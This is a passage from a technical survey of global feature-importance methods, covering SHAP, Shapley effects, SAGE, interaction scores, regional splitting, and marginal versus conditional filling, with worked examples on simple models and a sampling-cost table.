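An analyst who has already shuffled the table can avoid the factor by estimating the total index directly with Sobol′'s replacement formula. This takes two model runs per shuffled row for each feature, whereas KernelSHAP needs many sampled sets for every row it explains. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't recommend SHAP as a first choice for eliminating features, since better methods exist. They aim to give the many people who use it anyway a sound way to do so.

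### A guarantee about shuffled data

Even a tight bound would describe the model on the product distribution. If the SHAP values are exactly zero there, the conclusion also holds for the real data, because every real input belongs to the extended support. An approximate result may not carry over. Suppose two features each take 100 equally common values and are always equal in the real data. Real combinations then make up only 1% of the shuffled rows. If all the error falls on that 1%, a mean squared error of 0.001 over the shuffled rows means a mean squared error of 0.1 on real inputs. With more features, real combinations can be far rarer.

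The test can also overstate a feature's importance. A feature that changes the output only for impossible combinations of values may have a large mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled table, even though ignoring it would do no harm on real inputs. Shuffling protects against discarding a feature that the model uses on the extended support, but it does so by changing the input distribution that the claim is about.

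### Shapley effects

Mean absolute SHAP averages local explanations. The same credit-sharing formula can produce a global score directly if it is applied to a global quantity. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti (2024) arrange Shapley-based scores on a scale from local to global, and classify a score as global if it divides the variance of the output among the features.

The statistician Art Owen proposed sharing out the variance in 2014. His measure replaces $v_S(x)$ in the SHAP formula with the variance that the features in $S$ explain together, $\mathrm{Var}(E[Y \mid x_S])$. Song, Nelson and Staum named the results *Shapley effects* in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2016). Divided by the total variance, they are never negative and always add up to 1. For independent inputs, they are

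$$\mathrm{Sh}_i = \frac{1}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)} \sum_{u \ni i} \frac{V_u}{|u|},$$

so each always lies between the first-order and the total index. For the Ishigami function they are about 0.436, 0.442 and 0.122. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) concludes that they are worth computing only when the first-order and total indices differ widely or the inputs depend on one another.

A small Shapley effect is better evidence that a feature is dispensable than a small mean absolute SHAP. One term in its formula compares all the features with all except $i$, and this term equals $T_i/d$. The other terms can't be negative, so

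$$T_i \le d \,\mathrm{Sh}_i.$$

With 10 features, a Shapley effect of 0.001 guarantees a total index of at most 0.01. The bound is informative for every feature with a below-average effect, since the average is $1/d$. The argument doesn't assume that features are independent, so it holds on the real data without shuffling. In the grid example, feature 1 has a Shapley effect of 1 and feature 2 has a Shapley effect of 0, the opposite of SHAP's result. The explained variance depends only on combinations that occur, so the corners don't affect it.

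But on dependent data, a total index measures whether someone could predict the output without the feature, not whether the model uses it. A large Shapley effect is also ambiguous. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) considers a model that returns its first input and ignores the second. If both inputs have variance 1 and their correlation is $\rho$, the second has a Shapley effect of $\rho^2/2$. At a correlation of 0.8, the unused input receives 32% of the credit. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), this problem has led researchers to develop newer indices.

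Shapley effects are also hard to compute. Their definition involves every set of features, and when inputs are dependent, the analyst has to estimate what each set predicts using only combinations of values that really occur. Song, Nelson and Staum offer a sampling algorithm that makes the calculation feasible, but Owen and Prieur still regard computation as a serious challenge.

### SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, shares out the model's accuracy instead of its variance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features as the amount by which knowing them reduces the model's expected loss:

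$$v(S) = E\big[\ell(f_0, y)\big] - E\big[\ell(f_S(x_S), y)\big].$$

Here $y$ is the correct answer, $\ell$ is the loss, $f_0$ is the average prediction, and $f_S$ is the model's prediction averaged over the features outside $S$.

For SAGE, averaging local explanations gives exactly the right global quantity. Covert and colleagues show that a feature's SAGE value equals the mean of its SHAP values for the loss on individual inputs. The SHAP values keep their signs in the mean, because a feature that reduces the loss on some inputs and raises it on others should be credited only with its net effect. They still estimate the global value directly, which is much faster than explaining every input first.

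A SAGE value near zero doesn't show that the model ignores a feature. If a linear model gives an independent feature exactly twice the correct weight, its predictions are as far off with the feature as without it, but in the opposite direction. Under squared error, the feature's SAGE value is then zero, even though the feature changes almost every prediction.

A positive value also doesn't prove that the model uses the feature. Covert and colleagues point out that an unused feature can receive credit when it is correlated with one that the model does use. Their software ignores such correlations when it fills in missing features, which brings the scores closer to what the model computes. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) proves that this version avoids crediting irrelevant features under certain assumptions about the data.

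There is some experimental evidence that Shapley effects and SAGE select features better than mean absolute SHAP. Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, used artificial data with six known relevant features. They trained boosted decision trees on each of 100 random resamples and checked whether the six highest scores belonged to those six features. With 200 examples of the rarer class per feature, Shapley effects and SAGE found the correct six most of the time, while mean absolute SHAP rarely did. With 100 examples per feature, all three methods almost always failed, even though the models separated the classes almost perfectly.

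The comparison with SHAP covers only one type of model and two closely related artificial datasets. It also tests whether a score recovers the features that generated the data, but a model can predict well while relying on other features. Sarpong and Commey note, citing earlier counterexamples, that the fairness rules only the Shapley formula satisfies don't by themselves make its scores suitable for choosing features.

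## What does an average hide when features interact?

Two models can have identical importance charts and still respond to their features in quite different ways. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and take

$$f = x_1 x_2, \qquad g = \frac{x_1 + x_2}{4}.$$

Raising $x_1$ always raises the output of $g$, but it raises the output of $f$ if $x_2$ is positive and lowers it if $x_2$ is negative.

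The product $f$ consists of a single interaction, which SHAP splits equally between the two features, so each feature's SHAP value is $x_1x_2/2$. The sum $g$ has no interaction, so its SHAP values are $x_1/4$ and $x_2/4$. Since the absolute value of each input averages ½, mean absolute SHAP is ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/8 for each feature of $f$, and ¼ × ½ = 1/8 for each feature of $g$. A bar chart of these means would look the same for both models.

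| For each feature | $f = x_1x_2$ | $g = (x_1+x_2)/4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Shapley effect | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Total index | 1 | 1/2 |
| First-order index | 0 | 1/2 |

Shapley effects don't distinguish the models either, because they also split interactions equally between features. First-order indices do distinguish them, because learning $x_1$ alone removes half the variance of $g$ but none of the variance of $f$, whose average output is zero for every value of $x_1$.

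An importance chart therefore can't show whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Raising $x_1$ raises the output of $g$ everywhere, but raises the output of $f$ for only half the inputs. Restoring the signs of the SHAP values doesn't fix this, because a positive value means that the feature's current value pushes the output above average, not that a higher value would raise it further. At the input (−0.5, −0.5), $x_1$ has a SHAP value of 1/8 in $f$, yet raising $x_1$ lowers the output.

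### Why the scores at one input can't give a direction

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that this problem affects the family of attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score comes from its own function. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which accumulates gradients along a straight line from a baseline input to the input being explained.

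The theorems concern what one can infer from such scores about how the model responds when a feature changes. Suppose a bank's model has turned down a loan application, and the applicant wants to use the scores to decide whether to raise or lower one of the figures on the form. Any rule for deciding can be judged by how often it answers "raise" when raising is right and how often it answers "lower" when lowering is right. For a coin toss, these two rates add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a rich enough class of models, no rule based on the scores can guarantee rates that add up to more than 1.

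A one-feature example shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and compare two models:

$$A(x) = x, \qquad B(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x < 0,\\ -x & \text{if } x \ge 0.\end{cases}$$

At $x = 0.5$, model $A$ outputs 0.5 and its average output is 0, so completeness fixes the score of $x$ at 0.5. Model $B$ outputs −0.5 and its average output is −1, so its score is also 0.5. But near this input, raising $x$ raises the output of $A$ and lowers the output of $B$. Any rule that infers the direction of this effect from the score alone must give the same answer for both models, so it is wrong about at least one of them. Linearity extends the example to models with more features, because adding separate functions of other features doesn't change the score of $x$.

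The class of models has to include piecewise linear functions such as $B$, which ReLU networks can represent exactly. Linear models are an exception because their slopes are the same everywhere, so a feature's score, together with whether its value is above or below average, gives the direction.

The guarantee covers the worst model in the class, and a trained network may not be that bad. The gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right direction for small enough changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model at many values of the feature and looking at the outputs.

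Model $B$ has only one feature, so interactions don't cause its misleading score. They matter once we have explanations of many inputs. If we plot the SHAP values of $B$ against $x$, the points trace the curve of $B$, shifted by a constant, and the peak at zero is obvious. In any additive model with independent features, each feature's plot likewise traces that feature's term in the sum. For the product $f$, the points for $x_1$ form a bow tie, filling the space between two crossing lines with slopes of ½ and −½, and their average is flat. We can tell from the spread that $x_1$ interacts with another feature, but not which one.

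### Scores for pairs of features

The natural remedy is to give pairs of features their own scores. With two features, the interaction score at an input is

$$\psi_{12} = v_{12} - v_1 - v_2 + v_\emptyset,$$

where $v$ is the value function from the SHAP formula, the average output when only the listed features keep their values. For $f$, the three terms after $v_{12}$ are all zero, so the score is $x_1x_2$, the whole output. For $g$, the terms cancel and the score is zero. Averaging absolute scores gives ¼ for the pair in $f$ and 0 in $g$, which separates the two models at once.

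With more features, the analyst has to average such differences over sets of the other features, and methods vary in how they do this. Some also mix the effects of single features with interactions. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, compare methods on the function $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$, where $x_2$ has no effect of its own. The Shapley–Taylor index correctly assigns $x_1$ to the first feature, nothing to the second, and $x_1x_2^2$ to the pair. Another method scores pairs by applying SHAP to its own output, and it credits a quarter of the interaction to each feature as an individual effect. On our product $f$, that method would attribute half of the output to features acting alone.

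In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) describe a cruder measure, the H-statistic, which is the share of the output's variance that comes from interactions between one feature and all the others. For independent inputs, it equals the total index minus the first-order index, so it is 1 for both features of $f$ and 0 for both features of $g$. Herbinger and colleagues note that there is no agreed value at which an interaction counts as strong.

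None of these scores gives the direction of an effect. The pair score in $f$ is 0.25 at both (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), although raising $x_1$ has opposite effects at the two inputs. We would have to plot the output or the pair score over both features to see the reversal. That's easy for one pair, but a model with 1,000 features has 499,500 pairs, and estimating scores for all of them takes many more model runs.

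### When pair scores aren't enough

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that a single signed number per pair of features can't describe how features work together. Their example has three independent features, each on half the time. The model outputs 1 if an odd number are on and 0 otherwise.

As in the earlier example with 1,000 features, the average output is ½ until every feature is known. With the third feature unknown, the interaction score for any pair is therefore ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0. With the third feature known, the score is the actual output minus ½, so it is either ½ or −½.

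The scores depend on how the method combines these two cases. Methods that Aghilar and colleagues call faithful give every pair a score of zero, so a table of pair scores shows no sign of an interaction that determines the whole output. Projective methods average the cases and give each pair ¼ or −¼, so the table suggests three separate pair interactions that don't exist. A score of ¼ could also come from a real pair interaction, as in the product $f$ at (0.5, 0.5).

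The example is better evidence against stopping at pairs than against single-number scores in general. Aghilar and colleagues count the Shapley–Taylor index as faithful, but its result depends on the largest group of features it includes. If it includes triples, the pairs score zero and the triple scores ½ or −½, which describes the model correctly. If it stops at pairs, the formula that Baniecki and colleagues give assigns each pair ⅙ or −⅙. Aghilar and colleagues say their theorem shows an exact failure on this model, not an impossibility for all models.

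Their alternative gives each feature three numbers, based on how much knowing the feature reduces the prediction error in different contexts, where a context is a set of other features already known. *Uniqueness* is the smallest reduction in any context. *Redundancy* is the reduction with nothing else known minus the smallest reduction, and *synergy* is the largest reduction minus the reduction with nothing else known. If we average the squared errors over all inputs first, each feature of $f$ has a synergy of 2/9, each feature of $g$ has a uniqueness of 1/24, and the other numbers are all zero. This separates the models and doesn't require choosing pairs, but it still doesn't give a direction.

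Aghilar and colleagues applied the method to ten of GPT-2 small's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They scored the model on a task that requires naming the right person, using all 1,024 combinations of disabled heads. One head changed the score by only 0.02 when the other nine were disabled, but had a synergy of 0.46. Testing each head alone would therefore have missed it. But synergy uses a head's largest effect in any of 512 contexts, many of which leave most of the heads disabled, so a high value shows only that the head can matter and doesn't establish that it usually does when the model runs normally.

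### Splitting the inputs into regions

An alternative to adding scores is to divide the inputs into regions where a feature's effect is more consistent, and average within each region. The sum $g$ needs no split, but for the product $f$ the obvious split is at $x_2 = 0$. Raising $x_1$ always raises the output where $x_2$ is positive, with an average slope of ½, and always lowers it where $x_2$ is negative, with an average slope of −½. The false global claim about direction can then be replaced with two true regional claims. In each region, the first-order index of $x_1$ is ¾ instead of 0.

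Herbinger, Wright and colleagues developed GADGET, which searches for such splits automatically. It starts with one curve per input, showing how the output changes as one feature varies and the others keep that input's values. It then builds a decision tree whose splits make the curves within each region as similar as possible. They tested it on a small neural network trained on data in which the slope of $x_1$ was 3 if $x_3$ was positive and −3 otherwise. The average curve for $x_1$ was almost flat. One split, at $x_3 = -0.003$, removed 98.6% of the variation between the curves for $x_1$.

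SHAP values need recalculating after a split. In the region of $f$ where $x_2$ is positive, the original SHAP values of $x_1$ have an average slope of ¼ instead of the correct ½, because SHAP still assigns half of the interaction to $x_2$. Recalculating them with absent features filled in only with values from the same region corrects the slope.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) extend the approach in *GRANITE* by looking for regions where different explanation methods agree, such as one that ignores interactions and one that counts them in full. They prove that when features are independent and disagreement is measured by squared differences, the disagreement between these two methods equals the sum, over all features, of the gap between the total and first-order indices before division by the variance. Minimising the disagreement therefore minimises the interactions within regions.

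GRANITE was tested on three types of model that predict hourly bicycle rentals from ten features. Rentals peak at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single average curve for the hour fits neither. One split left 26–30% of the disagreement between individual and average curves. Trees with up to three levels of splits (at most eight regions) left only 3–4%. These figures come from test data not used to build the trees.

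The method works best when effects change abruptly. Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues illustrate it with the term $3x_1x_2$, where $x_2$ is always −1 or 1, so a single split on $x_2$ removes the interaction. In our product $f$, $x_2$ varies continuously, so the slope of $x_1$ still ranges from 0 to 1 within the region where $x_2$ is positive. Splitting the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal strips leaves $1/k^2$ of the interaction variance. Two strips leave a quarter, which is enough to get the direction right, but reducing it to 1% takes ten. A smooth interaction among several features would need far more regions than anyone could read. GRANITE can also split only to remove interactions among three or more features, which reduces the number of regions but requires the reader to look at plots of pairs.

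### Clustering the explanations

An older approach groups the explanations themselves. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) introduces GAM, which takes the absolute value of each attribution, rescales each explanation so that its scores add up to 1, and clusters similar explanations. For each cluster, GAM reports a typical explanation and the number of inputs.

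GAM works well when different groups of inputs depend on different features. In one test, only feature A was useful for half of the data and only feature B for the other half. It found clusters of 953 and 1,047 inputs, with 93% of the attribution on A in the first and 95% on B in the second.

GAM gets our two models backwards. Both features of $f$ always have the same SHAP value, so every explanation becomes 50% and 50% after rescaling. GAM would find one uniform population, although the effect of $x_1$ reverses within it. In $g$, the share of $x_1$ is $|x_1|/(|x_1|+|x_2|)$, which can be anything from 0 to 1. GAM could therefore separate inputs where $x_1$ dominates from inputs where $x_2$ does, although the model treats them all the same way.

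*Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) clusters inputs by how much the squared error grows without each feature. The method was tested on a model that outputs $x_1 + x_2$ when $x_6$ is zero or negative and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. It ranked the two features in use highest 97% of the time, compared with 41% for SHAP. SHAP does worse because it fills in $x_6$ with random values, which gives credit to features that matter only in the other half of the inputs. On a harder model with interactions inside the regions, the figures were 67% and 44%.

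Their measure also ignores signs, and they acknowledge that it fails on $x_2$ multiplied by the sign of $x_1$. They propose adding the signed error to the information used for clustering. This doesn't solve the problem in $f$, where the signed error for both features equals the output. The inputs (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5) produce the same output and the same errors, so clustering on these values can't separate them, even though raising $x_1$ raises the output at one and lowers it at the other. The same problem arises in their counterexample whenever $x_2$ can be positive or negative. Splitting on feature values, as GADGET and GRANITE do, avoids it.

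### When averages lose little

Many models may be closer to $g$ than to $f$. If a model's features are independent and don't interact, each feature's average curve describes its effect at every input, and nothing is lost by averaging the other features out. If only a few pairs interact, plots of those pairs supply most of what the single curves miss. Ibrahim and colleagues found something like this when they explained a network that separates poisonous from edible mushrooms. GAM produced three clusters, but with either of two gradient-based methods all three ranked odour first, with 27–29% of the attribution. One average would have served almost as well, at least for ranking. (GAM discards signs, so the clusters could still have differed in direction.)

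We can check how much an average might hide by adding up the first-order indices. For independent inputs, 1 minus the sum is the share of variance due to all interactions. It is also the smallest mean squared error, as a fraction of the variance, that any additive model can achieve. The sum is 0 for $f$ and 1 for $g$. It is 0.76 for the Ishigami function, and was 0.65 for the single weld photograph that Bahr and colleagues analysed. Even with a sum of 0.96, the best additive model would have a root mean squared error of a fifth of the output's standard deviation.

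The check has to use the same output scale (logit or probability) as the claim. A sum of 1 means that one curve describes a feature's effect at every input, but it doesn't by itself make a direction claim true, because the curve may rise and then fall, as it does for $B$.

The check can also miss rare reversals. Suppose we add a third feature to $g$ that is on for 1% of inputs and reverses the effect of $x_1$ on them. The interaction accounts for only 2% of the variance, so the first-order indices add up to 0.98. Yet the claim that raising $x_1$ raises the output is false for that 1%. Breaking the results down by segment would be a better way to find those inputs.

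Finally, the inputs must be independent. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ were always equal, either one would determine the product, so both first-order indices of $f$ would be 1. Their sum would be 2, even though the model still multiplies its features.

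## Which inputs should the average be taken over?

In the product model $x_1x_2$, the first-order index of $x_1$ is 0 when both inputs range from −1 to 1. If $x_2$ ranges only from 0.9 to 1.1, the same function returns almost exactly $x_1$, and the index rises to about 0.997. When the inputs are independent, $x_1$ has a mean of zero, and $x_2$ has mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, the index is

$$S_1 = \frac{m^2}{m^2 + s^2}.$$

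The wide range makes $m$ zero. The narrow one makes $m$ equal to 1 and $s^2$ only 0.0033.

Other global claims change as well. The total index of $x_2$ falls from 1 to about 0.003, so ignoring $x_2$ now causes almost no error. Raising $x_1$ now raises the output for every input instead of for half of them. If $x_2$ ranged from −1.1 to −0.9, the indices would be the same as for the narrow positive range, but raising $x_1$ would always lower the output.

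A feature's importance therefore depends on both the model and the input distribution. Choosing a range for each feature is enough to fix the distribution only if the features are independent. Otherwise, the analyst must also decide which combinations of values to include. Razavi and colleagues report that nearly all applications of sensitivity analysis assume uncorrelated inputs, and warn that ignoring correlation can heavily bias the results or even make them false. They also distinguish correlation, which is a property of the inputs, from interaction, which is a property of the model's response. For example, "San" and "Francisco" are correlated because they usually occur together in text, regardless of which model processes it.

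### Two ways to fill in a missing feature

To compute a SHAP value, the analyst needs the model's average output when only some features are known. *Marginal* filling takes the missing features from a random input, regardless of the known values. This is the interventional value function from the SHAP formula. *Conditional* filling takes them only from inputs that share the known values:

$$v_S^{\text{marg}}(x) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\sim S})\big], \qquad v_S^{\text{cond}}(x) = E\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big].$$

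The two agree when the features are independent. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how much they can differ, using an example in which two features are always equal and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model returns feature 1 and does not use feature 2.

When both features are 1, the output is 1 and the average output is ½, so the two features share ½ in credit. With marginal filling, learning feature 1 raises the expected output by ½ and learning feature 2 changes nothing, in either order, so feature 1 gets all the credit. With conditional filling, learning that feature 2 is 1 implies that feature 1 is 1 too, so whichever feature comes first raises the expected output by ½ and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature ¼.

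| | Feature 1 (read by the model) | Feature 2 (never read) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP, marginal | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| First-order index | 1 | 1 |
| Total index | 0 | 0 |

The variance-based indices also behave strangely. Each feature has a first-order index of 1, because either feature reveals the output, and a total index of 0, because the other feature can always replace it. With independent inputs, a feature's total index can't be smaller than its first-order index, and a group's total index can't exceed the sum of its members' total indices. Here the pair has a total index of 1, while its members' total indices sum to 0. An analyst who dropped both features because each had a total index of 0 would lose all of the output's variation.

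"Unimportant" therefore has several meanings, which *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines separately. One is that a feature adds no information beyond the other features, and another is that changing it leaves the function's value the same. Feature 1 is unimportant only in the first sense. The paper proves that these two meanings coincide for a deterministic, sufficiently smooth function if a feature is still spread over a range of values once the others are known, which is not the case for duplicate features.

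The distinction matters for a claim such as "the lending model ignores sex". If the model never receives the applicant's sex, the claim is true of the function. But its decisions may still differ between men and women, because occupation or income can be correlated with sex. The model could therefore fail demographic parity, a common fairness criterion that requires decisions to be statistically independent of sex.

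### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal filling with a causal argument. They treat the numbers entered into the model as causes of its output, and ask what happens if someone sets some of them and leaves the rest to vary as usual. Setting feature 2 to 1 doesn't change feature 1, even though observing that feature 2 is 1 gives information about feature 1. Marginal filling measures the effect of setting features. The argument concerns only the model's inputs, so it doesn't require a theory of what causes what in the outside world. For the same reason, marginal filling can show a loan applicant what would happen if the income entry on the form changed by itself, but not what would happen if the applicant earned more and so also saved more.

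The 2017 paper that introduced SHAP defines it with conditional filling and uses marginal filling only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal filling is the right definition. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) favour conditional filling and develop better ways to estimate it in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*.

Both teams ran tests on linear models (Aas and colleagues also tried nonlinear ones), and each found the other's preferred method inaccurate. Aas and colleagues measured accuracy against the exact conditional values, while Janzing and colleagues measured it against the exact marginal values, which for a linear model are each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. These experiments can't settle which definition is right, because each team used its own definition to measure accuracy.

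Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. To illustrate being true to the model, they use a logistic regression that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them, in order, with their averages. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log odds of default much faster than the conditional one. However, it was bound to do best, because the log odds are linear in the features and setting a feature to its average therefore removes exactly its marginal SHAP value. The experiment illustrates what the marginal values mean but gives little independent evidence that they are better.

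Their example of being true to the data uses gene activity in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to give weight to one gene from a correlated group and none to the rest. Ranking genes by mean absolute SHAP recovered more of the 40 with conditional filling, because genes with no weight in the lasso could also receive importance. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would want this, since the fitted model is only a means of learning about the disease. But the biologist could also switch to an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes and did about as well with marginal filling. It took seconds to fit, compared with six hours to estimate the quantities needed for conditional filling.

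*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger case for conditional filling. Two models can give the same output on every real input and still get different marginal SHAP values. In the example with duplicate features, this happens when one model uses only feature 1 and the other uses only feature 2, because marginal filling credits each model's output to the feature it uses. Conditional filling gives both models the same explanation, which suits a global claim that covers only real inputs, since any such claim about one model's behaviour is equally true of the other's.

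"The model uses feature 1 and not feature 2" is therefore a claim about a wider set of inputs, including some where the features differ. Such a claim can still be worth making, for example when the features are readings from two sensors, one of which may fail, and an engineer needs to know which one the model uses. The engineer can find out by running the model on mismatched readings, because data in which the sensors always agree can't show which one it uses.

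By contrast, conditional filling may reveal little about the particular model. Frye and colleagues prove that as a classifier's predictions approach the true probabilities, its conditional SHAP values come to describe how well the features predict the correct label. They checked this with a model that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. The results agreed with the original model's conditional values.

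### Inputs the model never meets

Marginal filling combines values from different inputs, so it can produce inputs that could never occur. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a dataset whose third feature is the product of the first two. Replacing the third feature alone almost always breaks this relationship. In text, replacing some words of a review with words from the same positions in another review usually produces a broken sentence. The model's responses to such inputs still affect the SHAP values of real inputs.

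Frye and colleagues measured how often this can make explanations wrong. They generated data with 20 features that were all noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In 1% of cases, the first five features were instead centred on the opposite value. They trained a model that detected these outliers perfectly, and counted an explanation as correct if the first five features had the five largest SHAP values. With marginal filling, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. With conditional filling, far fewer were wrong.

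This happens because combining features from an input centred on 0 with features from one centred on 1 creates a mismatch, so the method itself creates the outliers that the model detects. But the test gave conditional filling one advantage. Frye and colleagues had generated the data themselves, so they could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which an analyst with real data can't do.

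Global scores can go wrong in the same way. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether abalone, a kind of shellfish, were older than the median age. Its inputs included four weights and three lengths. They averaged signed SHAP values for the probability of the correct answer, which should give each feature's contribution to accuracy. Marginal filling gave one feature a large negative score, as though the model would do better without it. The weights and lengths are closely correlated, so many of the inputs made by combining values from different abalone described impossible animals.

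A model's responses to unrealistic inputs can also hide its dependence on a feature, as in the ring example, and a developer could exploit this to conceal reliance on a sensitive attribute.

### The cost of realistic filling

Conditional filling avoids impossible inputs, but it requires the distribution of the missing features given the known ones, for every subset of features. Aas and colleagues note that this distribution is seldom known, and they estimate it by assuming a standard form of dependence or by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the input. Frye and colleagues train either a generative model to fill in the missing features or a second network to predict the original model's output from partial inputs. The explanation then depends on two models, and an error in either can change it.

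Averaging only over examples in the data that match the known features doesn't work well. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) considers an input whose feature values are all unique in the dataset, as often happens with precise measurements. Once any one feature is known, only that input matches. The first feature in each ordering therefore gets all the credit, and averaging over orderings gives every feature an equal share, whatever the model computes. Adding a tiny amount of noise to a dataset can produce this result for every input. Counting nearby values as matches helps, but then the scores depend on how close a value must be to count.

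Conditional filling can credit features that the model ignores, even when the conditional distribution is estimated perfectly. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features, but it used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional filling still gave the other seven nonzero scores. In a fairness study, someone could take such a score as proof that the model uses a protected attribute when it doesn't. Chen and colleagues see a use for these scores, because they can reveal that a model depends indirectly on an attribute its developers deliberately left out.

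The scores also depend on which features the analyst lists. Kumar and colleagues derive formulas for how adding an exact copy of a feature changes the scores. For the product $x_1x_2$, with both inputs ranging from −1 to 1, each feature gets half the credit when there is no copy. Adding a copy of $x_2$ to the dataset gives $x_1$ two-thirds of the credit and $x_2$ and its copy a sixth each, although every prediction is the same. A claim that $x_1$ matters more than $x_2$ would then be a result of the duplicate column.

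Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for conditional SHAP values, attributes the continued popularity of marginal values to simpler computation and convenient software. Neither reason is relevant to whether marginal values suit a particular claim. An analyst who wants to know which features the function uses should use marginal filling, and should also explain shuffled inputs, since zero scores on real inputs alone don't prove that a feature has no effect. Conditional filling suits claims about what a feature's value indicates about the output on real data. Analysts with enough compute for both should report both, because a large gap between them suggests that dependence between features affects the result.

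### How sensitivity analysts handle dependence

The simplest remedy is to treat dependent inputs as a group. If the groups are independent of one another, the variance decomposition works as usual, with each group in place of a single input. The duplicate features form one group with a total index of 1, which is correct and avoids dividing the credit between them. Aas and colleagues do something similar for SHAP by clustering dependent features and reporting a combined score for each cluster. As with the gradient bounds for blocks of inputs, a group's score can't support a claim that the model uses one member but not another.

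Shapley effects give each input its own score, but that score mixes the effects of interaction and dependence between inputs. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that when inputs are dependent, the output no longer divides uniquely into individual effects and interactions. In the duplicate example, each feature has a Shapley effect of ½, although the model never uses feature 2.

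Gradient bounds now also cover some dependent distributions. Heredia describes the dependence with a *copula*, a function that specifies how inputs vary together, separately from each input's own distribution. A weighted inequality proved for one distribution can then be carried over to any other with the same copula, including some heavy-tailed distributions for which the ordinary Poincaré inequality fails. This is useful when a standard copula can describe the inputs, as with a few physical quantities in an engineering problem, but no comparable formula describes how the words of an English sentence depend on one another.

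### The prompts a language model receives

Analysts of a language model may not even know how often each kind of real input occurs. Outside researchers rarely see the prompts that users send, and the mix changes as people find new uses for the model. Suppose that rewording a request changes the answer for 1% of programming prompts and 30% of medical ones. If 5% of prompts are medical and the rest are about programming, rewording changes 2.45% of answers. If the medical share grows to 20%, the figure rises to 6.8%, even though the model hasn't changed.

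Reporting the rate for each kind of prompt lets others recalculate the overall rate for a different mix. Shares of variance can't be averaged this way, because the total variance also depends on how much the outputs differ between kinds of prompt. SHAP values also need recomputing, since changing the mix changes the inputs that supply values for missing features. Recalculation can't account for kinds of prompt that were absent from the sample.

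Sarpong and Commey recommend that anyone who publishes attributions report the assumptions behind them, including how they filled in missing features. A global claim similarly needs a description of its sample, including the source and date of the prompts and how the researcher chose them. For example, "the model ignores customers' names" could become "in 2,000 English support requests from March 2026, replacing the customer's name with one from another request changed the model's decision 1% of the time".

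## How many samples does a global claim need?

Suppose replacing the customer's name changes a model's decision on 20 of 2,000 support requests. The estimated rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 1.5%. Claims about importance or interactions usually need more runs, because the analyst has to run several altered versions of each sampled input.

### What each measure costs

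The table gives the computation required for $d$ input variables, where $N$ is the number of sampled inputs and $r$ is the number of random paths in Morris's method. The last two columns assume $N = 1{,}000$ and $r = 20$.

| Measure | Cost | 23 inputs | 500 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary effects | $r(d+1)$ runs | 480 | 10,020 |
| First-order and total indices | $N(d+2)$ runs | 25,000 | 502,000 |
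| The same, plus pairwise indices | $N(2d+2)$ runs | 48,000 | 1,002,000 |
| Mean squared gradients | $N$ backward passes | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The first row is the cost of Morris's method, which pyDOE3's *Sampling Designs*, a guide to a software library, recommends for preliminary screening.

The design for first-order and total indices starts with two independent samples, $A$ and $B$. Each is a table with $N$ rows, one per sampled input, and a column for each feature. For every feature $i$, the analyst makes a hybrid table by copying $A$ and replacing its column $i$ with column $i$ of $B$. With $d$ features, that makes $d+2$ tables of $N$ rows.

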